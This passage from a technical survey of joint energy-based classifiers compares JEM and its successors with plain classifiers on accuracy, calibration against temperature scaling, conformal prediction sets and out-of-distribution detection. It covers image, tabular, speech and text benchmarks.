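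VERA also still uses sampling chains to generate images. Grathwohl and colleagues computed its FID scores on images they had refined with 100 sampling steps after training. At λ = 1, the FID was 27.5 with this refinement and 32.4 without it.

### HDGE: contrast with other training images

Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, avoided both the chains and the generator. Their model, HDGE (hybrid discriminative-generative energy-based model), gives equal weight to log p(y|x) and log p(x|y). It approximates the second term by comparing each image with many others:

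$$\log p(x|y) \approx \log \frac{\exp f(x)[y]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp f(x_i)[y]}$$

This softmax compares the logits of one class across many images, whereas an ordinary softmax compares the logits of different classes for one image. The sum in the denominator replaces the partition function for class y. Its N = 65,536 terms come from a queue of network outputs from earlier batches, so the method needs no extra passes through the network. In practice, the denominator also includes the image itself, which keeps the fraction below 1. The loss therefore has a lower limit, unlike JEM's.

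HDGE is more accurate than the ordinary classifier, with 96.7% against 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 80.9% against 79.9% on CIFAR-100. Grathwohl and colleagues list only 74.5% for HDGE on CIFAR-100, but they compare it with a classifier at 74.2%, so their figure probably comes from networks without batch normalization.

But HDGE barely models the density, because the images in the sum are real ones and not samples from the model. The logits that minimize such a loss satisfy

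$$\exp f(x)[y] \propto \frac{p(x|y)}{p(x)} = \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}$$

with a constant that may differ between classes. The log p(y|x) term fixes those constants. If the classes are equally common, the exponentials are then the class probabilities times a single constant, and their sum is the same for every image. A network that fitted the loss perfectly would assign the same density to every training image. The contrastive term therefore acts more like a second classification loss. It also puts no direct constraint on the log-sum-exp of unfamiliar inputs, which never enter the loss.

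The experiments are consistent with this. Liu and Abbeel report no FID for HDGE alone. To generate images, they added JEM's log p(x) term and trained it with SGLD, which brought back the computation that the chains require. They suggest that the contrastive term mainly separates categories and does little to estimate density.

### ST-JEM: bad samples lose their influence

Sustek and colleagues put SGLD samples into the same kind of softmax. Their method, ST-JEM, typically adds 8 samples to a batch of 64 real images, and the loss for each real image compares its logit with those of the whole group. Each sample affects the weights in proportion to its share of the softmax, whereas the original JEM gives every sample full weight. In Knopov's collapsed runs, real images had a log-sum-exp of about −1 and samples about −37. If their class logits differed by the same amount, a sample would have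 e^−36 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the influence of a real image.

Sustek and colleagues report that their training method does not diverge and gives higher accuracy than the original JEM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, the method distorts the density even when the sampler works perfectly, because samples already appear in proportion to their probability and the softmax weights them by that probability again.

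They also trained a version with no SGLD samples, which resembles HDGE. It classified as well as ST-JEM or slightly better, so they concluded that the accuracy gain does not come from the generative part. Adding more samples improved the images but slightly reduced accuracy.

### Accuracy against a matched classifier

These papers use different baselines, so the next table compares each hybrid with the closest plain classifier, one that uses batch normalization and SAM in the same way. The FID for JEM on CIFAR-100 again comes from the runs by Yang and colleagues.

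| Data | Method | Plain classifier | Hybrid | Difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JEM | 93.6% | 92.9% | −0.7 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | JEM++, M = 20 | 96.2% | 94.1% | −2.1 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SADA-JEM, K = 20 | 97.2% | 96.1% | −1.1 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VERA, λ = 0.01 | 93.6% | 93.2% | −0.4 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | HDGE | 95.8% | 96.7% | +0.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | HDGE with JEM's log p(x) | 93.6% | 94.4% | +0.8 | 37.6 |
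| CIFAR-100 | JEM | 74.2% | 72.2% | −2.0 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | JEM++, M = 20 | 81.3% | 75.9% | −5.4 | 33.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SADA-JEM, K = 20 | 83.4% | 77.3% | −6.1 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | VERA, λ = 0.01 | 74.2% | 72.2% | −2.0 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | HDGE | 79.9% | 80.9% | +1.0 | – |

The methods that model the density without a contrastive term all lose accuracy, and they lose more with 100 classes than with 10. The contrastive methods gain about a point. The combined HDGE and JEM model generates images and still beats its plain classifier, but the gain comes from the contrastive term. Without batch normalization, HDGE alone reaches 94.6%, and adding the density term lowers this to 94.4%. In the table, SADA-JEM best balances accuracy and image quality, but plain classifiers with SAM outperform every hybrid.

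### Noise schedules in place of fixed noise

JEM's sampler adds the same small amount of noise at every step. Diffusion models, a kind of score-based model, instead remove noise in stages, and their training needs no samples from the model. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, describe the usual loss, *denoising score matching*. One adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation γ to a real image, giving x̃ = x + γz, and trains the gradient of the model's log-density to point back towards x:

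$$\left\| \nabla_{\tilde{x}} \log p_\gamma(\tilde{x}) + \frac{z}{\gamma} \right\|^2$$

As in SGLD, the partition function drops out of the gradient. If noise with γ = 0.1 moves a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6, then z = 1 and the target slope is −10, which would push the pixel back down.

EGC (2023), an energy-based classifier and generator, uses a classifier to denoise images. The network takes a noisy image and returns logits, whose softmax gives the class probabilities. The gradient of the logits' log-sum-exp with respect to the pixels gives the denoising direction. A schedule of noise levels replaces JEM's fixed-noise chains, and training no longer needs a replay buffer, but the network must learn the density at many noise levels. Each weight update must also differentiate through a gradient with respect to the pixels, which takes more computation and memory than an ordinary update but avoids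 the K sequential steps of JEM's sampler.

Score matching is nearly insensitive to the relative sizes of distant clusters in the data, which matters for anyone who wants to use the density itself. If two such clusters have shares w₁ and w₂, the log-density near the first is roughly log w₁ plus the log-density of that cluster alone, so w₁ vanishes from the gradient. When OuYang and colleagues varied one cluster's share between 0.2 and 0.8, the gradients stayed almost identical. They call this *mode blindness*. An energy trained only on gradients could therefore rate one kind of familiar image as far more probable than another without any basis in the data.

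OuYang and colleagues' remedy, DiffCLF, adds a classification task to score matching, in which the model uses its densities at several noise levels to identify which level produced a noisy sample. This task alone cannot fully determine the densities, because multiplying all of them at a point by the same factor does not change the answer, just as adding c(x) to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged. Score matching removes this ambiguity, and they prove that the true densities are the only minimizer of the two losses together. They applied the method to Gaussian mixtures, to combining generative models and to sampling from physical systems, but not to a classifier of labelled images, so its value for hybrid training is unknown.

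### Beyond 32 × 32 images

Yang and colleagues identify image size as the main limitation of SADA-JEM and its predecessors. The usual 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 one, so each sampling step in a convolutional network takes about 49 times as much computation. Larger images also need more steps to maintain quality. They consider the method too computationally demanding for ImageNet without a more efficient sampler. Some later JEMs reduce the computation by working in the compressed latent space of an autoencoder.

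Stabilized training has made it possible to use other kinds of data, including speech. Sustek and colleagues used ST-JEM to classify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from 80 frequency-band energies for each short frame and its neighbours. The original JEM had failed on this task. The trained model could generate speech-like sounds, and a few SGLD steps could remove some noise from corrupted recordings, though Sustek and colleagues describe the denoising results as preliminary.

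Grathwohl and colleagues tested VERA on four tabular data sets with only 10 labelled examples per class and the rest unlabelled. The data came from particle collisions, satellite and radar measurements of crops, motion sensors, and MNIST digits treated as lists of numbers.

| Data | Labelled examples only | Virtual adversarial training | JEM | VERA | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 81.2% | 86.7% | 54.2% | 88.3% | 90.9% |
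| Crops | 87.8% | 94.5% | 18.5% | 94.9% | 99.7% |
| Motion | 81.0% | 84.0% | 77.2% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
| Digits | 91.0% | 98.6% | 10.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% |

VERA is 7 to 9 points more accurate than the labelled-only baseline, which fits the theory that a generative term helps most when labels are scarce. Part of the gain may come from an extra loss term on the entropy of the predictions, which does not need a density. On the crop data, JEM with SGLD did worse than always predicting the most common crop, which would be 26.1% accurate. These accuracies are from validation data, so they may be slightly optimistic.

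### The tabular study

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, from November 2026, is the broadest test outside images. It tests four families of joint model on 29 data sets, of which five are large tables with 12,330 to 101,766 rows and 24 are small ones with at most 2,000. The families are energy-based models, diffusion models, *probabilistic circuits* (networks of simple distributions with exact likelihoods) and *tabular foundation models* (transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, which classify new rows by reading the training table as context). Each method ran with five random seeds on each data set, at several computing budgets, and the study counted every floating-point operation.

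Two of the energy-based models are JEMs. One uses SGLD with a replay buffer, plus exact resampling for categorical columns. The other, JEM-ED, uses *energy discrepancy*, which needs no chains during training. It perturbs each real row x slightly, perturbs the result M more times to get candidates x₁ to x_M, and minimizes

$$\log\Big(w + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\big(E(x) - E(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

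with w = 0.5. The loss falls as the real row gets a lower energy than the candidates, but it can't go below log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. JEM's loss has no such limit.

The prediction score in the table below combines accuracy, AUROC for the classes, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). The prediction score is 0 for a model that always predicts the class frequencies and 1 for a perfect classifier. The generation score is 0 for a generator that draws each column independently and 1 for real rows.

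| Model | Large: accuracy | Large: prediction | Large: generation | Small: accuracy | Small: prediction | Small: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM with SGLD | 82.7% | 0.372 | 0.434 | 83.2% | 0.544 | 0.603 |
| JEM-ED | 85.4% | 0.476 | 0.481 | 82.9% | 0.495 | 0.610 |
| Same network, labels only | 85.3% | 0.461 | – | 82.2% | 0.483 | – |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 85.4% | 0.487 | – | 84.0% | 0.597 | – |
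| Probabilistic circuit | 84.7% | 0.458 | 0.870 | 78.4% | 0.416 | 0.676 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 86.2% | 0.497 | 0.836 | 87.4% | 0.668 | 0.934 |

On small tables, both JEMs predict better than the same network trained only on labels, mainly because their probabilities are more reliable. The study interprets the generative term as a regularizer there, but notes that the plain network's lack of dropout, weight decay and early stopping may have influenced the results. XGBoost, which used early stopping, beats both JEMs on small tables and needs only about 31 million operations to fit and predict. On large tables, the JEM with SGLD predicts worse than the plain network, and JEM-ED is only slightly better than it.

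Both JEMs are weak generators. On the large tables, they score 0.10 and 0.16 on a test of whether another classifier can tell generated rows from real ones, while real rows score 0.996.

Training with energy discrepancy at M = 4 takes 4.4 trillion operations on the large tables. SGLD with K = 20 takes 470 trillion because it has to evaluate the network for every possible value of each categorical column. The measured times differ much less, at 25 seconds for energy discrepancy and 47 seconds for SGLD. Accuracy hardly changes between M = 1 and M = 128, so small values of M are enough.

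The study also compared each joint model with a pair made up of a separately trained classifier and generator, within the same computing budget. On large tables, a pair was at least as good at every budget. On small tables, a joint model did better only at medium budgets, where TabICL scored 0.786 overall against 0.770 for the best pair. With more computation, a pair reached 0.799 and the best joint model 0.790. The best pairs often combined the generator from a joint model with a classifier that needs little computation, such as XGBoost.

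No energy-based model was the best joint model at any budget. However, the study did not tune any method to individual data sets and did not test out-of-distribution detection or adversarial robustness, two of the main reasons for training a JEM.

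## Calibration

On small tabular datasets, the main benefit of joint training was better-calibrated probabilities. Grathwohl and colleagues had reported the same kind of benefit for images, and later papers on joint energy-based models (JEMs) measured it again. However, temperature scaling can also improve an ordinary classifier's calibration by fitting a single parameter after training, so the hybrids need to do better than that.

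### Why confidence runs ahead of accuracy

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

The cross-entropy loss encourages overconfidence. Suppose a two-class network gives a training image the logits (2, 0), and the first class is correct. That class gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. Doubling the logits to (4, 0) raises the probability to 0.982 and cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003. The predicted label stays the same throughout. Once a large network labels almost every training image correctly, it can keep lowering its loss just by making its logits larger.

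The network makes more mistakes on new images than on training images. If it is right on 90% of the test images that get logits like these, the average loss on them is lowest when the gap between the logits is log 9 ≈ 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Training pushes the gap past this point because the network makes too few mistakes on the training images to limit the gap. Guo and colleagues saw this in the ResNet's training curves, where the test loss rose late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

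"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports worse calibration in networks that are deeper or wider, use batch normalization, or have less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but it does not claim that these factors cause the miscalibration.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best for Guo and colleagues divides every logit by the same number, the *temperature* T:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)[y]/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)[y']/T)}$$

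Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T, chosen to minimize the cross-entropy loss on labelled images that the network did not train on, while the weights stay fixed. For example, a network that gives logits of (4, 0) but is right 90% of the time needs T = 4/2.2 ≈ 1.8. The division does not change which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same. The held-out images can be the ones already set aside for choosing hyperparameters, and fitting T takes almost no computation.

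### How a density term could restrain confidence

A JEM's generative term acts on the class logits, so it tends to raise confidence on real images and lower it on the sampler's images. Any direct reduction in overconfidence must therefore come from the sampler's images. These resemble photographs but have no labels for the network to memorize, and lower confidence on them may carry over to new photographs. The term may also improve calibration by regularizing the shared weights, as weight decay does.

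He, Xiong and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* that a network that models p(x) can be less confident on improbable inputs. This works if the logits of the unlikely classes stay about the same from input to input. For example, logits of (6, 0) have a log-sum-exp of 6.0 and a confidence of 0.998, while logits of (1, 0) have a log-sum-exp of 1.3 and a confidence of 0.73. But the loss does not require this pattern. Logits of (1, −5) have a log-sum-exp of 1.0 and still give a confidence of 0.998.

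### Results on images

Grathwohl and colleagues concentrated on CIFAR-100, where higher error rates leave more room for overconfidence. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed its error rate. The baseline, the same network trained only on labels, was highly overconfident. Grathwohl and colleagues described JEM as nearly perfectly calibrated, though it was 2 points less accurate. Yang and Ji report an ECE of 4.87% for JEM, which is lower than the baseline's but well above zero, and 3.3% for JEM++.

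When JEM was trained with only 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, adding unlabelled images improved its calibration but not its accuracy, perhaps because they show a network which inputs are typical but not which class they belong to. Holding out 400 of those labels to fit a temperature would leave a tenth fewer for training. Grathwohl and colleagues argue that JEM, unlike such rescaling methods, needs no additional data, but they did not compare the two experimentally.

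Neither Yang and Ji nor Yang and colleagues included temperature scaling in their calibration experiments, but other papers provide figures for comparison. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) measured an ordinary Wide ResNet of the size that Yang and colleagues used. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested the JEM that Grathwohl and colleagues released. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

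| Model | Figures from | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Yang and colleagues | – | 5.5% |
| JEM | Yang and colleagues | 92.9% | 4.2% |
| JEM++ | Yang and Ji | about 94% | 2.35% |
| SADA-JEM, K = 10 | Yang and colleagues | 96.0% | 2.04% |
| Wide ResNet | *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* | 95.5% | 2.15% |
| Wide ResNet with temperature scaling | same | 95.5% | 0.93% |
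| Wide ResNet, squared-error loss | same | 95.8% | 0.92% |
| JEM | Augustin and colleagues | 92.8% | 3.9% |
| ResNet-50 with temperature scaling | Augustin and colleagues | 96.2% | 1.0% |

SADA-JEM's ECE of 2.04% is well below the ordinary classifier's 5.5%, but that baseline is probably weak. An overconfident classifier with 96.2% accuracy, the figure Yang and colleagues list for their softmax classifier, could not have an ECE above 3.8%. A classifier without batch normalization, which has about 6.4% error, could reach 5.5%. SADA-JEM's ECE is barely lower than that of the Wide ResNet with 95.5% accuracy, and temperature scaling cuts the Wide ResNet's ECE to less than half of SADA-JEM's.

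The models compared here have the same architecture and roughly the same accuracy, but the figures come from separate papers, and ECE depends on details such as the number of bins. A difference of 0.1 points therefore means little. The gap of about 1.1 points between SADA-JEM and the rescaled network is harder to dismiss, since the rescaled network's ECE has a standard deviation of only 0.2.

Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the squared error of the predicted probabilities (the Brier score) gave an ECE of 0.92% without a density term or held-out data. This weakens the argument that JEM is worthwhile because it needs no held-out data. Temperature scaling raised this network's ECE to 1.88%, so it does not help every classifier.

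Augustin and colleagues used temperature scaling to minimize ECE for the models they trained. It is unclear whether they also rescaled the downloaded JEM, but its ECE of 3.9% is close to the 4.2% that Yang and colleagues report, which suggests they did not. The ResNet-50 that Augustin and colleagues trained is also more accurate than the JEM and has a different architecture. A fairer test would be to rescale a hybrid and a matched classifier, then compare them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studies ordinary classifiers with and without rescaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

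More sampling does not seem to help, since Yang and colleagues found that a larger K made SADA-JEM's calibration slightly worse. Liu and Abbeel report that HDGE was better calibrated on CIFAR-100 than the same Wide ResNet trained on labels alone, and that calibration was best when the two loss terms had equal weight. HDGE's contrastive term acts more like a second classification loss than a density model, so its gain is weak evidence that modelling the inputs improves calibration. Liu and Abbeel did not compare HDGE with temperature scaling either.

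### Language-understanding models

He et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text encoder, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. SGLD needs to take small continuous steps, which discrete text doesn't allow, so they trained the energy by *noise-contrastive estimation*. A GPT-2 language model generated imitations of training sentences from copies with 40% of the text masked, and the classifier learned to distinguish the real sentences from the imitations. They mostly used eight imitations per real sentence. When GPT-2 generated samples without the masked copies, the classifier distinguished them from real sentences too easily to learn much.

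They define the model's density as the language model's density multiplied by exp(LSE(x)). The language model's density then cancels from the probability that a sentence is real:

$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + 8\exp(-\text{LSE}(x))}$$

The log-sum-exp therefore learns how much more probable a sentence is in the real data than among the imitations, and the language model supplies the rest of the density. He et al. also tried two other energies, one from a separate output layer and one from the largest logit alone.

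GLUE's development set was the only labelled data available for testing, so the experiments used half of it to fit the rescaling methods and the other half for testing. The table gives averages over nine test sets. The score is accuracy, except on one task, where it is a correlation coefficient.

| Method | Held-out labels | Average score | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | 0.802 | 10.2% |
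| Temperature scaling on training data | no | 0.802 | 9.6% |
| Joint training, separate energy output | no | 0.801 | 7.3% |
| Joint training, log-sum-exp | no | 0.807 | 6.3% |
| Joint training, largest logit | no | 0.815 | 6.9% |
| Temperature scaling on held-out data | yes | 0.802 | 7.2% |
| Scaling and binning on held-out data | yes | 0.802 | 5.2% |

All the rows use the same encoder and have similar scores, so the comparison is well matched. Without held-out labels, joint training is clearly a better choice than temperature scaling, which hardly works on training data because the network already classifies most of it correctly. More fine-tuning steps made the ordinary model's calibration worse, so joint training's gain does not come simply from its extra computation.

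When held-out labels are available, joint training's advantage over temperature scaling depends on one task, RTE. On RTE, joint training with the log-sum-exp has an ECE of 14.8%, against 23.5% for temperature scaling. The accuracies reported for this task are all consistent with a test set of only 138 examples. Over the other eight test sets, the average ECE is 5.3% for joint training and 5.2% for temperature scaling.

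The separate energy output gives about three quarters of the log-sum-exp's improvement without using the class logits, so most of the benefit seems to come from sharing the encoder. The log-sum-exp and largest-logit models did tend to be less certain about high-energy reviews in the film data. For one sarcastic review, the ordinary model assigned a probability of 99.4% to the wrong label, and the largest-logit model assigned it 65.5%. He et al. did not see this pattern on every task.

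### Calibration on shifted inputs

All the image results above use test images from the same source as the training images, so they do not show whether a JEM remains calibrated on blurred or noisy images. Published measurements of this seem rare or missing.

The closest evidence comes from MNLI, one of He and colleagues' tasks, which has a second, "mismatched" test set from genres absent from the training data. The shift is mild, since the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning falls only from 87.6% to 87.2%. Its ECE rises from 6.7% to 6.8%, while the ECE of joint training with the log-sum-exp rises from 3.2% to 4.4%, so joint training is still better calibrated, but by a smaller margin. With temperature scaling on held-out data, ECE rises from 2.4% to 2.6%, although He and colleagues may have fitted the second temperature on mismatched text.

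Augustin and colleagues also measured average confidence on several image sets from outside CIFAR-10, where a cautious model should be unsure. JEM averaged 69.7% and the ordinary classifier 62.0%. The difference may partly reflect how they rescaled the models, but it is not evidence that the density term makes a network cautious about unfamiliar images.

The temperature fitted by temperature scaling is only right for data like the held-out set. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that temperature scaling gave a low ECE under slight shifts, but the ECE rose significantly as the shift increased. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports one case with cartoon images in which temperature scaling lowered the calibration error only from 17.1% to 16.6%. The paper's own method, designed for such shifts, had errors of 5.8% to 7.1%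 on cartoons with three networks.

Some remedies also require little computation. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) recalibrates an ordinary classifier on held-out images and five increasingly pixelated copies of them. This improved results on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though the test corruptions were of other kinds, and the choice of corruption for calibration made little difference. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* varies the temperature by input, and had consistently lower calibration error than a single temperature on motion-blurred CIFAR-10 images. A hybrid would have to beat these methods for calibration under shift to justify its training computation.

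### Prediction sets from an ordinary classifier's energy

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning several labels. *Conformal prediction* builds a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It scores how badly each label fits the input, and uses held-out data to find the threshold that 95% of the correct labels' scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is below the threshold. The guarantee requires the new inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

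In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) multiply each score by a smooth positive function of the log-sum-exp, computed from an ordinary classifier with no generative training. This is equivalent to dividing the threshold by that function, so familiar inputs get a strict threshold and unfamiliar ones a loose one. They compare two CIFAR-100 images, one easy and one that the network mislabels. The network is almost equally confident in both, at 1.0 and 0.998, but the log-sum-exp is 32.5 for the easy image and 14.1 for the hard one. The function nearly equals the log-sum-exp at values this large, so the hard image's threshold is about 2.3 times as high.

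The table gives the average number of labels per set with APS, a common score based on the softmax probabilities. Coverage was the same with and without the energy.

| Data (number of classes) | 95% coverage: APS | With energy | 99% coverage: APS | With energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 6.91 | 6.49 | 25.79 | 22.90 |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 3.99 | 3.84 | 39.08 | 32.93 |
| Places365 (365) | 14.28 | 12.98 | 46.81 | 40.73 |

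The gains are largest at high coverage. At 90% coverage, the prediction sets for CIFAR-100 stay almost the same size and those for ImageNet grow slightly, from 1.60 to 1.66 labels. The energy helps more when some classes are rare in training. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, it reduced the sets at 95% coverage from 17.2 labels to 13.3.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-100 network photographs of places, which belong to none of its classes, so no prediction set could be correct. The coverage guarantee no longer applies in this case, but a large set at least warns the user. Using the energy with APS increased the average set size from 14.9 to 93.4 of the 100 labels. With RAPS and SAPS, the average size grew only from 8.95 to 9.05 and from 8.82 to 9.53, so the strength of the warning depends heavily on the base score. The experiments did not include a JEM, so it is unknown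 whether training the energy as a density would make the sets more useful.

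## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

An unusually large prediction set is an indirect sign that an image may belong to none of the known classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks for this directly by computing one score per input and flagging the input if the score falls below a threshold. A hybrid model has an obvious candidate for this score because it models the distribution of the inputs. But an ordinary classifier also provides scores without generative training, so a hybrid has to detect OOD inputs better than those scores do to justify the extra training.

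### Three scores

The first score is the log-density, log p(x), which Nalisnick and colleagues use in the rejection rule for their flow. For a JEM, the log-sum-exp of the logits ranks inputs in the same order.

The second is the classifier's confidence, which needs no density model. It works to the extent that a network assigns lower confidence to unfamiliar images, and Grathwohl and colleagues note that it tends to work better in more accurate classifiers.

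They also propose a third score, the negative length of the density's gradient with respect to the pixels:

$$s(x) = -\left\| \nabla_x \log p(x) \right\|$$

In high dimensions, the points of highest density are not typical samples. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its peak at the origin, where the density is about e^1,536 times that of a typical sample. Yet nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from the origin, because there is far more volume at that distance. A density threshold would accept the origin even though the distribution almost never produces a point near it. Grathwohl and colleagues expect the density to change rapidly around such a point, so a steep gradient should indicate that the point is atypical.

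The Gaussian is a counterexample. The gradient of its log-density at x is −x, which has length 0 at the origin and about 55 at a typical sample, so this score would rank the origin as the most in-distribution point. The gradient is therefore at best a rough proxy for probability mass, and the evidence for using it is experimental.

### Why density alone can fail

Grathwohl and colleagues tested a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10, using low density to flag out-of-distribution inputs. Its AUROC against SVHN was 0.05, meaning that it gave the SVHN house number a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photograph in 95% of pairs. The AUROC was close to chance on CIFAR-100 (0.55) and on the celebrity faces of CelebA (0.57). Flagging high density instead would raise the SVHN AUROC to 0.95 but leave the other two near chance.

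Part of the explanation is that a density over 3,072 pixel values depends heavily on how well neighbouring pixels predict one another, which they do best in smooth images, whatever the images show. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect in EBMs in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. They generated random noise, averaged it over blocks of different sizes, and measured the density the models assigned to the results. EBMs trained without labels gave the smoother noise a higher density, while an EBM trained with labels was unaffected.

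Labels did not rescue Glow, however. A version that models each class separately scores 0.07 on SVHN.

### What JEM achieved

The table gives AUROCs from Grathwohl and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10. The blended images are mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Score | Model | SVHN | Blended CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Glow | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
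| Density | Du and Mordatch's EBM | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Density | JEM | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Confidence | Wide ResNet | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Confidence | JEM | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gradient length | Glow | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Gradient length | JEM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

JEM's density separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones clearly better than Glow's does on all four sets. It is still the worst of JEM's scores, because the same network's confidence and gradient norm both do better on every set.

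JEM's confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs slightly worse than the plain Wide ResNet's on SVHN and the blends, slightly better on CIFAR-100, and much better on faces. JEM averages 0.83 over the four sets and the Wide ResNet 0.79, and all of that lead comes from the faces.

Two artificial tests show a weakness in JEM's class probabilities. On images of uniform random noise, JEM's density scores a perfect 1.0, as expected, since its sampling chains start from such noise and training raises the noise's energy. Its confidence scores only 0.41, so JEM is usually more certain about the class of pure noise than about the class of a photograph. The plain Wide ResNet's confidence scores 0.97, so the generative term made noise improbable under JEM without making its predictions on noise any more cautious. On images in which every pixel is zero, JEM's density scores 0.51, no better than guessing,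 while the Wide ResNet's confidence scores 0.99.

### Later joint models

JEM's successors detect unfamiliar images much better. The next table combines AUROCs from Yang and colleagues, who developed SADA-JEM, and from the VERA paper by Grathwohl and colleagues.

| Model | Score | SVHN | Blended CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM++, M = 20 | Density | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
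| JEM++, M = 20 | Confidence | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| VERA | Density | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| HDGE | Density | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 5 | Density | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 10 | Density | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 20 | Density | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| SADA-JEM, K = 20 | Confidence | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

With 20 sampling steps, SADA-JEM's density detects out-of-distribution inputs better than its confidence does on every dataset tested. The theory of hybrid models predicted this result, but the original JEM did not achieve it. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to using unaltered images in the density term. JEM and JEM++ learn the density of cropped and padded copies, which spreads their probability over a wider range of images, including some that resemble out-of-distribution inputs.

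That can't be the full explanation. VERA reportedly also leaves out the altered copies, yet it scores 0.33 on CelebA, meaning it gives a face a higher density than a CIFAR-10 photograph in two out of three pairs. JEM++ keeps the altered copies and scores 0.80 there. The VERA paper suggests that sampling chains may help detection in a way that a generator doesn't, but leaves the question open.

HDGE's results make the role of the sampling chains even less certain. It uses no samples from the model and barely models the density, yet it reaches 0.96 on SVHN and 0.91 on CIFAR-100. Its log-sum-exp must be measuring something other than how common an image is, probably how strongly the network responds to the features of the known classes.

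In SADA-JEM, more sampling steps improve detection on all four sets but make the generated images worse, so image quality is a poor basis for choosing among these models as detectors. Longer chains may improve detection by reaching more of the low-energy regions far from the data, which training can then correct.

### The energy score of an ordinary classifier

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) compute the *energy score*, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits, for a classifier that has had no generative training. The score needs one forward pass and no tuning, and the classifier keeps its accuracy because its weights don't change.

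They compare it with confidence, to which it has a simple relation:

$$\log \max_y p(y|x) = \max_y f(x)[y] - \text{LSE}(x)$$

The log of the softmax confidence is the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp. Both terms tend to be high on familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. For instance, the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) give the same confidence but very different log-sum-exps. Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 photograph with a confidence of 1.0 and a house number image with 0.99, while the two images' energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

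It is less obvious why the score should be higher on familiar images in the first place, given that the cross-entropy loss is indifferent to any constant added to all the logits of an image. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training images. One can check this by following a single gradient step on the logits. The step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own probability, so the log-sum-exp changes in proportion to

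$$p(y|x) - \sum_{j} p(j|x)^2$$

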